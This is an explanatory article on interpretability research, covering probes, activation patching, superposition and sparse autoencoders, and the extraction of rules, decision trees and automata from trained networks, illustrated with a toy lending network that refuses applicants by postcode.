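# How neural networks represent complex concepts and reach decisions, and how far interpretability research has recovered either

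## What it means to find a concept or a decision algorithm in a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers, called weights, that nobody chose by hand. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The finished network may translate or play chess well, but it comes without a description of how it does so. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) traces concern about this to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what went on inside it.

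Interpretability research tries to supply the missing description. Some researchers avoid the problem by using models that people can read from the start, such as decision trees, which classify an input by comparing one variable at a time with a threshold. Others train an opaque network first and examine it afterwards. Bau describes an early success from 1986. The researchers who popularized backpropagation, now the standard training method, studied the weights of a small network that distinguished symmetric rows of pixels from asymmetric ones, and found a correct algorithm that they could follow. Mechanistic interpretability attempts the same for much larger networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand.

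An interpretability study might find a concept, which is a property of the input that the network represents. It might also find a decision algorithm, which is the procedure by which the network gets from what it represents to its output. Evidence for a concept is much easier to find than evidence for an algorithm, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

### From input to output

A hypothetical lender works in five districts with the postcodes A1 to A5. Its network receives six numbers per applicant. One is the applicant's spare income after debts, in thousands of pounds. The other five represent the districts, with a 1 for the applicant's own district and a 0 for each of the others.

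Between input and output sit two hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero (an operation known as ReLU). The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. The income neuron has a weight of 1 on spare income and 0 on everything else. The district neuron has a weight of 1 on A2, A3 and A5 and 0 elsewhere. The output is a score:

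score = income neuron − 100 × district neuron − 10

The lender approves the loan if the score is above zero. An applicant from A1 with £18,000 of spare income produces the activations 18 and 0, which together form the layer's activation vector. The score is 8, so the lender approves the loan. The same applicant from A2 produces 18 and 1 and a score of −92. Applicants from A2, A3 and A5 need more than £110,000 of spare income to outweigh the district neuron, so the network refuses nearly all of them because of their postcode.

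Language models are much bigger, and most are transformers, a design that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in detail. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two blocks. The attention block fetches information from earlier positions in the text. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time and contains a layer of neurons much like the lender's. Neither block replaces the vector it receives; each adds its own output to it. With $x^{l}$ for the vector after layer $l$, and leaving out a rescaling step,

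$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attention}^{l} + \mathrm{FeedForward}^{l}.$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Because each block only adds to the stream, a researcher can work out how much each one contributed directly to a given token's score. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

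### Simple features and nontrivial concepts

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Some features are simple, such as the presence of a given word in a sentence or a curve in an image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that respond to curves of a certain radius at one particular orientation. Other features are nontrivial concepts, which the network has to compute because they aren't directly visible in the input. For example, no single piece on a chessboard shows that mate follows in three moves, and a false sentence about the capital of Australia looks just like a true one.

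The result of that computation may still be represented simply in the activations. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) think of features as directions in activation space. The further the activation vector extends along a direction, the more strongly that feature is present. They expect features to be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input, with only the last step, from feature to activation vector, being linear. One reason to expect this linear representation is that a neuron in the next layer can pick up a direction in a single step.

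People have to define a nontrivial concept before they can search for it, which is hardly a problem with edges or words. Suppose an auditor suspects that the lender's network represents whether an applicant lives in a poor district. The auditor could define "poor" by mean income, unemployment, or the share of rented homes. These definitions will agree on many districts and disagree on some, and the network's representation may not match any of them. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe a case involving a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers at first could not find a linear readout of the board because they had labelled the pieces black and white. A linear readout worked when others labelled them as the player's own and the opponent's. For a related reason, Elhage and colleagues decline to define a feature as whatever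 humans find interpretable. A network that predicts protein folding, for example, may depend on a chemical structure that nobody has named yet.

The network may also rely on something else that usually accompanies the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites image models that recognise elephants more by their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The lender's district neuron has the same ambiguity. If A2, A3 and A5 happen to be exactly the districts with a mean income below £25,000, its activation fits both "poor district" and "on a list of three postcodes" perfectly.

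### Decoding, use and procedure

Someone who reports finding a concept in a network could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the concept can be decoded from the activations. A stronger one is that the network uses the concept to produce its output. The strongest is that they know, step by step, how the network produces that output.

Researchers test decoding with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a label that people have assigned to each input. In its usual linear form, which *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) writes out, the probe multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a learned weight vector $w$ and squeezes the result into a probability:

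$$P(\text{concept present} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x).$$

For the lender, the auditor would record activations for a few thousand applicants, label each applicant by whether the home district is poor, train the probe on some of them and test it on the others. The probe would score perfectly, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. Bereska and Gavves warn that a probe's accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents, which is one reason to keep probes simple. Here even a linear probe on the raw input would succeed, because the five district numbers already determine the answer. The same probe would have to fail on the input for its success on the activations to point to something the network computed.

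Decoding a concept from a network's activations also doesn't show that the network uses it. If the lender's network had a third neuron that responded to the coastal districts A4 and A5 but had a weight of zero in the score, a probe would read "coastal" from the activations without error, even though no loan would ever depend on it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat probes as a source of hypotheses that interventions then have to confirm.

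In an intervention, a researcher changes an activation or a weight and records what happens to the output. Setting an activation to zero or to its average is called ablation, adding a direction to push the behaviour one way is called steering, and copying in a value from another run is called patching. Bereska and Gavves illustrate patching with a language model that completes sentences about landmarks. The researcher runs the model on "Colosseum in Rome" and stores the activations, runs it on "Eiffel Tower in Paris", then repeats the second run with one activation replaced by its stored value from the first. If the prediction changes from Paris to Rome, that activation matters to the answer. For the lender, the auditor takes the applicant from A2 and patches in the district neuron's value from the A1 run. The score rises from −92 to 8 and the refusal becomes an approval, whereas patching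 the coastal neuron has no effect.

Interventions can mislead too. Suppose training had produced two identical district neurons, each strong enough to cause a refusal on its own. Switching one off in a refused application changes nothing, so the auditor might conclude that it plays no part. Yet switching it on in an approved application produces a refusal. The first patch tests whether the neuron is necessary and the second whether it is sufficient, and a redundant neuron can be sufficient without being necessary. Patching also shows only what differs between the two inputs. Sharkey and colleagues point out that swapping activations between prompts about the capitals of France and Italy can locate what makes the answer Paris rather than Rome, but not what makes it a city.

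Even a clean result does not show the network's full procedure. The auditor knows that the district neuron drives refusals but not what makes it respond. Knowing the procedure means knowing how the network computes each intermediate value from the inputs and how it combines those values, well enough to predict its output on new cases and after new interventions. Researchers usually express such an account as a circuit, a subset of the network's features and the weights between them that they claim carries out a task.

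The curve detectors in InceptionV1 show how much evidence this can take. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neurons, collected natural images that do so, drew artificial curves, and rotated pictures until one detector stopped responding and the next started. They then examined the weights and found that simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer feed the later ones through strong positive weights, laid out in the shape of the curve. They also set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the rebuilt detectors behaved much like the originals. These tests still do not rule out some rare other stimulus that activates the neurons. For the lender, the corresponding evidence is short. The district neuron has three weights of 1, on A2, A3 and A5, and no figure for anybody's mean income appears anywhere in the network.

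In a large model, researchers normally pick a task, use patching to find the components that matter for it, propose a role for each component and test those proposals. Sharkey and colleagues report that circuits found this way can approximate the network well on average over a task but poorly on any individual input.

### The same behaviour from different procedures

Behaviour does not reveal the procedure that produced it, and two short programs show why. Both take an applicant's spare income and postcode, and `decide_by_income` also looks up the district's mean income in a table. All amounts are in thousands of pounds.

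```
REFUSED = {"A2", "A3", "A5"}

def decide_by_list(spare_income, postcode):
    if postcode in REFUSED:
        return "refuse"
    return "approve" if spare_income > 10 else "refuse"

MEAN_INCOME = {"A1": 41, "A2": 22, "A3": 19, "A4": 30, "A5": 24}

def decide_by_income(spare_income, postcode):
    if MEAN_INCOME[postcode] < 25:
        return "refuse"
    return "approve" if spare_income > 10 else "refuse"
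```

The programs make the same decision for every possible applicant from the five districts, but their decisions can differ if a district's income changes or a new district is added. If mean income in A2 rises to 27 and the lender updates its figures, the income program starts approving people there, while the list program still refuses them. If the lender opens a sixth district with a mean income of 18, the list program approves its residents, but the income program refuses them once it has the figure.

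The district part of the list program is a lookup table that stores an answer for each case and has none for a new one. The income program applies a general but crude rule. A third possibility is a bag of heuristics, many narrow rules whose effects add up to the output. A network might subtract a few points for a short tenancy, subtract a few more for an employer common in A2, and add some for a long-held bank account. Each rule works for some applicants, and the total could track the lender's refusals closely without any part of the network representing how poor a district is. All of these are decision algorithms in the broad sense, and one network can mix them. The differences between them matter most on inputs unlike the training data. How a person would do the task is not a reliable guide to which algorithm a network uses. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned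 to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a method its investigators understood only afterwards.

This is the difference between fidelity and faithfulness. A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, fitted to imitate a network's outputs, and its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the network performs. A tree that splits on mean district income would have 100 per cent fidelity to a network running the list program, but it would be wrong about how that network decides. In work on circuits, as Sharkey and colleagues note, "faithfulness" instead means how closely a circuit approximates the whole network's behaviour, which is closer to fidelity. There are also formal criteria for a correct explanation, which vary in strictness.

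Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. An auditor who changes only the postcode on an application and sees the decision change has shown that the postcode matters, which may be enough for a discrimination complaint. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka contrast with the mechanistic approach, estimate the influence of each input in a related way. But no black-box test can tell the two programs apart on the five existing districts, because both give the same output for every input there. Asking the model for its reasons is also a black-box method, because the explanation is another output. Sharkey and colleagues cite several studies in which language models' written reasoning did not entirely match how they reached their answers.

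White-box methods also use the weights, the activations, or the gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each internal number. This access makes the two programs easy to distinguish, because only one contains a table of incomes that can be edited.

### When a neuron has no single meaning

The lender's network was easy to read because each neuron did one job. In trained networks, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and is then called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and *VITAL* (2025) lists units in another image network that respond to both mattresses and race cars, or to both burritos and the bodies of dogs. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to follow, since a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of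 25 relations.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. (How well it describes large networks is in dispute.) A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a network that has to squeeze five features into two numbers and then recover them:

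$$z = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}z + b).$$

When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition causes interference, which is easy to calculate for the pentagon. Its five directions have length 1, and each feature's reading is the dot product of its direction with the stored vector. When only the first feature is active, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31 and the other two are −0.81. A small negative bias followed by ReLU removes all the false readings. When the first and third features are active together, each has a reading of 0.19, while the inactive second feature has a reading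 of 0.62. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are rare and seldom coincide. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that common or important features tend to get cleaner directions, and that packing rare or unimportant ones together does less harm.

If features overlap in this way, looking at neurons one by one will not recover them. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do it by other means. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate model, trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $h$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from $h$:

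$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad x' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h = \sum_i h_i f_i.$$

The vectors $f_i$ are the dictionary, and $h_i$ gives the strength of entry $i$ on this input. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the $h_i$ to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the error. Users don't specify which concepts to look for, so an autoencoder, unlike a probe, can find features they had not thought of. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that one neuron that had been difficult to interpret split into separate features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and striped patterns. The paper presents this as an early example rather than systematic evidence.

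The reconstruction can lose a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, that replaced the original activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model's accuracy at predicting text fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The entries also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. Even a good dictionary describes only the activations, while the procedure that turns one set of activations into the next is in the weights. If the lender's auditor found an entry that responds to poor districts, they could patch it, but they would still have to study the weights to learn how the network computes and uses it.

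## Rules, trees and automata fitted to a network's behaviour

One of the oldest ways to explain a trained network is to build a readable model that gives nearly the same answers, such as a list of if-then rules, a decision tree or, for networks that process sequences, a finite automaton. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) traces the first rule-extraction method to 1988. Most of the methods in the 89 papers it reviews suit only networks with few layers.

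### Rules from outside and from inside

Researchers classify rule-extraction methods by how much they use the network's internals. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its inputs and outputs alone. Decompositional methods find a rule for every hidden and output unit, then chain these into rules from inputs to outputs. Eclectic methods also examine the units but produce rules linking inputs directly to outputs.

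The lender's network from the previous section is small enough to analyse by hand. A decompositional method would first describe the district neuron ("on if the postcode is A2, A3 or A5") and then the output ("approve if spare income is above 10 and the district neuron is off, or if spare income is above 110"). Substituting the first rule into the second gives a complete account of the lender's decisions. A pedagogical method would submit a few thousand applications and look for a pattern in the answers. It could find the same rule without looking at any neurons, but only if some of the applicants from A2, A3 and A5 had more than £110,000 to spare. Otherwise it would produce a rule that the lender refuses everybody in those districts.

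Decompositional methods have a different problem. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that these methods assume each unit is effectively either on or off after training. The district neuron behaves like that, but the income neuron can take any value from zero upwards. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, also complained that existing decompositional algorithms usually produced far too many rules for anyone to follow. Their own algorithm, TREPAN, is pedagogical and became the model for much later work.

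### TREPAN

TREPAN takes the network's training examples and replaces each true label with the label the network outputs, because the aim is to copy the network, including its mistakes.

Ordinary tree-learning programs divide a fixed set of examples into smaller and smaller groups, so near the bottom of the tree they may have to choose a test based on only a few examples. TREPAN avoids this by using the network as an oracle that can label any input. At each node, it generates random inputs that meet the conditions for reaching that node and runs the network on them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs, real and generated together, before choosing a test.

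TREPAN's generated inputs are a weak point because it draws each variable from its own distribution in the training data, ignoring most of the correlations between variables. Since the lender's network receives the district as five separate numbers, TREPAN could generate an applicant who lives in both A1 and A2. The network would still produce a score, and TREPAN would fit the tree to it.

Each test in the tree can be an m-of-n expression, which is true when at least m of n conditions hold. For example, "2 of {spare income below 10, tenancy under a year, postcode A2}" is true of anyone who meets at least two of those conditions. The same test needs three clauses when written with "and" and "or". TREPAN builds these expressions greedily, starting with the single condition that best separates the classes and then trying to add others, either keeping m the same or raising it by one.

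Most tree programs finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN instead expands whichever node offers the largest possible gain in fidelity, scoring each node $n$ by

$$f(n) = \mathrm{reach}(n) \times (1 - \mathrm{fidelity}(n)),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that receives 40 per cent of inputs and gets 90 per cent of them right scores 0.04. A node that receives only 10 per cent but gets half of them wrong scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

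It stops at a node when almost all the inputs that reach it get the same label. It keeps querying the network until there is less than a 5 per cent chance that the most common label covers under 95 per cent of those inputs. The user can also cap the size of the tree, and Craven and Shavlik capped it at 15 internal nodes (nodes that contain a test).

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins), recognising DNA that codes for protein, and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with no more than 40 units. For comparison, they trained trees directly on the data with C4.5, a standard program.

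| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

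The trees copied from the networks were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. They also had fewer nodes, but counting nodes slightly favours them because one m-of-n test can list several conditions. If each condition is counted separately, the promoter tree averages 23.8 conditions, against 11.2 for C4.5.

The fidelity figures are averages over all test cases, so they can be high even when fidelity is low on the cases the network gets wrong, which matter most to an auditor. In the promoter results, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3 per cent of cases, and the network was 3.0 points more accurate overall. Because the task has only two classes, exactly one of them was right in each disagreement, so the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7 per cent of cases. The network was wrong on 9.4 per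 cent altogether, so the tree reproduced only about four in ten of its errors. *NN2Rules* (2022) measures fidelity on the network's errors separately, because people often use explanations for debugging.

In his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) later applied TREPAN to a network that predicted exchange rates and another that controlled lifts. Many variants of TREPAN followed. Li, Song and colleagues (2022) survey combinations of networks and trees, and report that several variants replaced the m-of-n tests with ordinary ones because m-of-n tests are awkward with many input variables. They also think that ordinary trees are no longer expressive enough to approximate deep networks.

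### Fidelity against size

A bigger tree can usually copy a network more closely, but it is harder to read. Better algorithms improve this trade-off, sometimes only slightly. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) compared its trees with those of CART, a standard tree-fitting program, on a network trained on 569 breast cancer cases. Fidelity to the network, scored out of 1, was 0.956 for the new trees and 0.949 for CART. On a prostate cancer dataset, the figures were 0.842 and 0.820.

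*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) adds a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that, with high probability, the tree will disagree with the network on only a small share of new inputs. The paper's algorithm, TREPAC, learns from the network's answers as TREPAN does, but it uses PAC theory to estimate how many labelled examples and internal nodes the tree needs. The paper applies it in a case study of gender bias in language models based on BERT, a Google model from 2018. The guarantee is a real improvement on a fidelity score from one test set, but it covers only new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sampled ones. On a different population of inputs, the tree could disagree with the network much more often.

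*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) instead presents RENTT, a method that converts a network's weights into a tree matching the network's output on every input, however large the tree has to be.

### Soft trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, thought it wise to stop trying to understand a deep network through its hidden units. They proposed instead to train a decision tree that would do the same task and whose decisions could be explained.

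Every internal node of a soft tree looks at the whole input. It multiplies the input $x$ by a learned set of weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and turns the total into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

$$p(x) = \sigma(x \cdot w + b).$$

Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the possible answers, and the tree outputs the probabilities from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. Averaging over all the leaves would be slightly more accurate, but explaining a single decision would then involve every node in the tree. Frosst and Hinton trained the tree on targets that combined the true labels with the network's predictions, a technique called distillation. A network's prediction carries more information than a label because it may show that a handwritten 3 looks a little like an 8.

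On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 reached 94.45 per cent accuracy when trained on the labels alone and 96.76 per cent with distillation from the network, which itself reached 99.21 per cent. On a dataset of printed capital letters, described by numerical measurements, distillation raised the accuracy of a tree of depth 9 from 78.0 to 81.0 per cent, while the group of networks it learned from reached 95.9 per cent. The tree and the networks must therefore have given different answers for at least 14.9 per cent of the letters.

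Frosst and Hinton acknowledged that their tree mimics the network's function but "works in a completely different way". One of their trees predicted the result of Connect Four games from board positions, and distillation raised its accuracy from 78.63 to 80.60 per cent. Its first node separated games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. Frosst and Hinton took this as an insight into Connect Four. It may well be one, but it isn't evidence that the network made the same distinction.

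### Trees for game policies

Copying a network that plays a game is harder, because one wrong move changes every later position. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows how badly fidelity can mislead here. In its example, the best policy (the rule for choosing a move in each position) is to walk left along a corridor and step down at one particular square to collect the full reward. A copy that always walks left agrees with this policy everywhere except on that square but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the best policy by reaching the other end.

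Their algorithm, VIPER, therefore gives more weight to positions where a mistake can lose a lot of reward. First the network plays some games, and VIPER records which move it chooses in each position. VIPER then trains a tree on these records, sampling each position in proportion to the gap in expected reward between the network's play and the worst available move. Next the tree plays, reaching positions that the network's own games might never have reached. VIPER labels these with the moves the network would make and adds them to the data. After a number of rounds (80 in one experiment), VIPER keeps the best tree.

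The trees varied widely in size. Cart-pole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright, needed a tree of 3 nodes, one test and two leaves. A toy version of the video game Pong needed 31 nodes, and the Atari version needed 769. All three trees matched the networks' perfect scores. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189.

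Bastani and colleagues wanted the trees mainly for verification. They measured how much a position in Atari Pong could be disturbed before the tree's choice of move changed. This took under three seconds per position. Reluplex, a tool for checking networks directly, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four positions with a comparable network, at lower precision, and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

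Using an automatic solver, Bastani and colleagues found that the tree could lose at toy Pong. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and might miss it. They added one node at the top of the tree to handle this case, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not have this flaw, but they point out that it might have others nobody has found. Anyone who wants a safe Pong player can use the tree, but the proof gives no assurance about the network to someone who has to keep it.

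### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector, its state, after each symbol. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has a fixed, usually small, number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. For example, four states are enough to recognise strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, because the automaton only has to track whether each count is odd or even. If a recurrent network has learned a rule like this, a person could read the rule from the matching automaton.

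Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapted Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L\* in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). L\* learns an automaton from a teacher that can classify any string and judge whether a proposed automaton is correct, supplying a counterexample if it isn't. A trained network can easily classify strings, but nobody can check a proposed automaton against it on infinitely many strings.

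Weiss and colleagues approximate that comparison using the network's state vectors, which makes the method partly white-box. They build a second, rougher automaton by sorting the vectors into groups, starting with a single group, and compare it with the automaton that L\* has proposed. When the two automata classify a string differently, the researchers run the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, the string becomes the counterexample and L\* revises its proposal. If the grouping was too coarse, they split a group and continue the comparison. Even if the two automata eventually classify every string the same way, the network may still differ from both.

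On seven standard test languages, the method recovered the right automaton in under two seconds each time. Weiss and colleagues then trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and in 36 cases recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on.

Balanced parentheses are a harder case, because no finite automaton can handle brackets nested to unlimited depth. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks on strings with up to 11 levels of nesting. Each successive automaton handled one more level, and the final ones handled up to 8 levels and agreed with the networks on 99.98 per cent of the training strings. When the search used random strings instead of comparing states, the automata reached only 2 levels for one network and 3 for the other. Comparing states also revealed an unbalanced string that one of the networks wrongly accepted, even though that network had classified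 all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly.

Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had made no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @, but it produced no usable automaton. The largest candidate had 134 states, and its accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe what this network had learned. They had learned very little about the network from its perfect test results, and they advise extreme caution with such results in general. The same caution applies to a surrogate's fidelity, which is also measured on a finite set of tests.

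### A tree that agrees everywhere

For networks built from ReLU units, it is possible to remove the disagreement altogether. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, pointed out that such a network can be rewritten as a tree, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves it formally. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

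A ReLU neuron has only two modes, on (it passes its total on) and off (it gives zero). Once we know which mode each neuron is in, nothing is left but addition and multiplication by constants, so the output is a linear function of the inputs. Two tests settle the modes, and four combinations are possible:

```
if x1 + x2 > 1:              # h1 is on
    if x1 > x2:              # h2 is on
        output = -x1 + 3*x2 - 1
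    else:
        output = x1 + x2 - 1
else:                        # h1 is off
    if x1 > x2:              # h2 is on
        output = -2*x1 + 2*x2
    else:
        output = 0
```

At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, for instance, both neurons have the value 0.5 and the network's output is −0.5. The first leaf gives −1 + 1.5 − 1, which is also −0.5. The tests are oblique, meaning each compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold, whereas an ordinary tree tests one input at a time.

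The same method works for deeper networks. Once the tests for the first layer have fixed its modes, the second layer's inputs are linear functions of the original inputs, so its modes depend on further linear tests. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm that builds the oblique tree directly from the weights, and proves that the tree matches the network for any fully connected ReLU network with a single linear or logistic output. RENTT covers other piecewise linear activation functions. A smooth activation function must first be approximated by linear pieces, which can multiply the number of cases.

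Even without that complication, the number of cases is the trouble. Each neuron in the first layer divides the space of inputs along a line, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. With $n$ neurons in one layer and $d$ inputs, the number of regions, and so of leaves the tree needs, is at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n}{k}.$$

For two neurons and two inputs, this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 leaves, as in the example. For 100 neurons, it gives 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 leaves with two inputs and about 1.9 × 10¹³ with ten. Reading that many leaves at one per second would take around 600,000 years, even though the network has only about 1,200 weights and constants. In the other direction, *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) showed that $M$ neurons are enough to encode an oblique tree with $2^M$ leaves.

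The network is much more compact than the tree because all the regions share its neurons. Once it computes a useful quantity, every later calculation can use the result. In the tree, that quantity has to be repeated in each leaf where it matters, multiplied through and merged with everything else. So although the tree matches the network exactly, it makes the organisation of the computation harder to see. The conversion can still be useful for small networks, or for looking up the one leaf that applies to a particular input. For example, an applicant refused by the lender could learn the exact formula behind the decision.

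### Are symbolic models easier to understand?

People disagree about whether a tree of that size would count as an explanation. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms a human can understand. A very deep tree meets that definition if its inputs mean something to people, and so does the source code of the Linux operating system, although nobody could run either in their head. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the stricter standard of simulatability, which requires that a person be able to carry out the model's computation. A person can always list the tests that led to a particular move, but VIPER's larger trees fail this standard because no one could play Pong by working through a tree with 769 nodes.

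Cynthia Rudin (2019) makes the practical case for symbolic models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that fields such as criminal justice and medicine should use models that are interpretable from the start. An explanation fitted to a black box afterwards must be wrong somewhere, because if it always agreed with the black box, it could replace it. If a hospital diagnosed patients with the heart disease network and used TREPAN's tree to explain the results, about 6 per cent of patients would see an explanation for a diagnosis that the network had not made. Using the tree to make the diagnoses would lower accuracy by 2.7 points, but every explanation would be true of the model that made the decision.

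That trade might be a good one for heart disease, with 13 input variables, but for the letters it would mean giving up 14.9 points. Rudin's advice also doesn't help anyone who has to understand an existing network with no readable alternative of similar ability, such as a large language model.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that symbolic models are easier to understand than neural networks. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), he argues that they look clear because people have attached familiar words to their parts, and that these words hide the hard problem of connecting a symbol to the thing in the world it is supposed to stand for. Suppose a tree for the lender has a node labelled "poor district". The label makes the node easy to read, but the tree would make the same decisions if the label were "node 7". To find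 out whether the node tracks poverty, one would have to examine when it is true and what it depends on, as the auditor must for the district neuron.

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn argues instead that the complexity comes from the domain. On this view, any system that recognises speech or plays a game well must contain a lot of detail about speech or the game, whether that detail is written as rules or weights. VIPER's results partly support this, since the same algorithm needed 3 nodes for balancing a pole and 9,757 for a running robot. But some of a tree's complexity can evidently come from the method used to produce it. Bastani and colleagues also copied the Atari Pong network with DAGGER, an older imitation algorithm, and the smallest DAGGER tree that played perfectly had 7,967 nodes, compared with 769 for VIPER.

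Commenters on these posts raised two objections. One is that when a person builds a symbolic model and chooses its labels, the labels are grounded by design. In the lender's `decide_by_income` program, the programmer decided that `MEAN_INCOME` would hold mean income, and somebody enters the figures. No one made a comparable decision for a hidden neuron. The objection seems right for models that people write by hand and for the input variables of a tree, but not for every symbolic model. The soft tree for digits tests weighted sums of pixels, and no one chose a meaning for those sums.

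The other objection is that the structure of networks creates difficulties beyond labelling. Even a researcher with a good theory of what each feature means would have to separate features that overlap in the same neurons. A network may not be divided into meaningful parts at all, whereas a decision tree's parts are at worst unlabelled. Neither Wentworth's argument nor 1a3orn's removes that difference, and much of the work on superposition is an attempt to deal with it.

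### The procedure behind the answers

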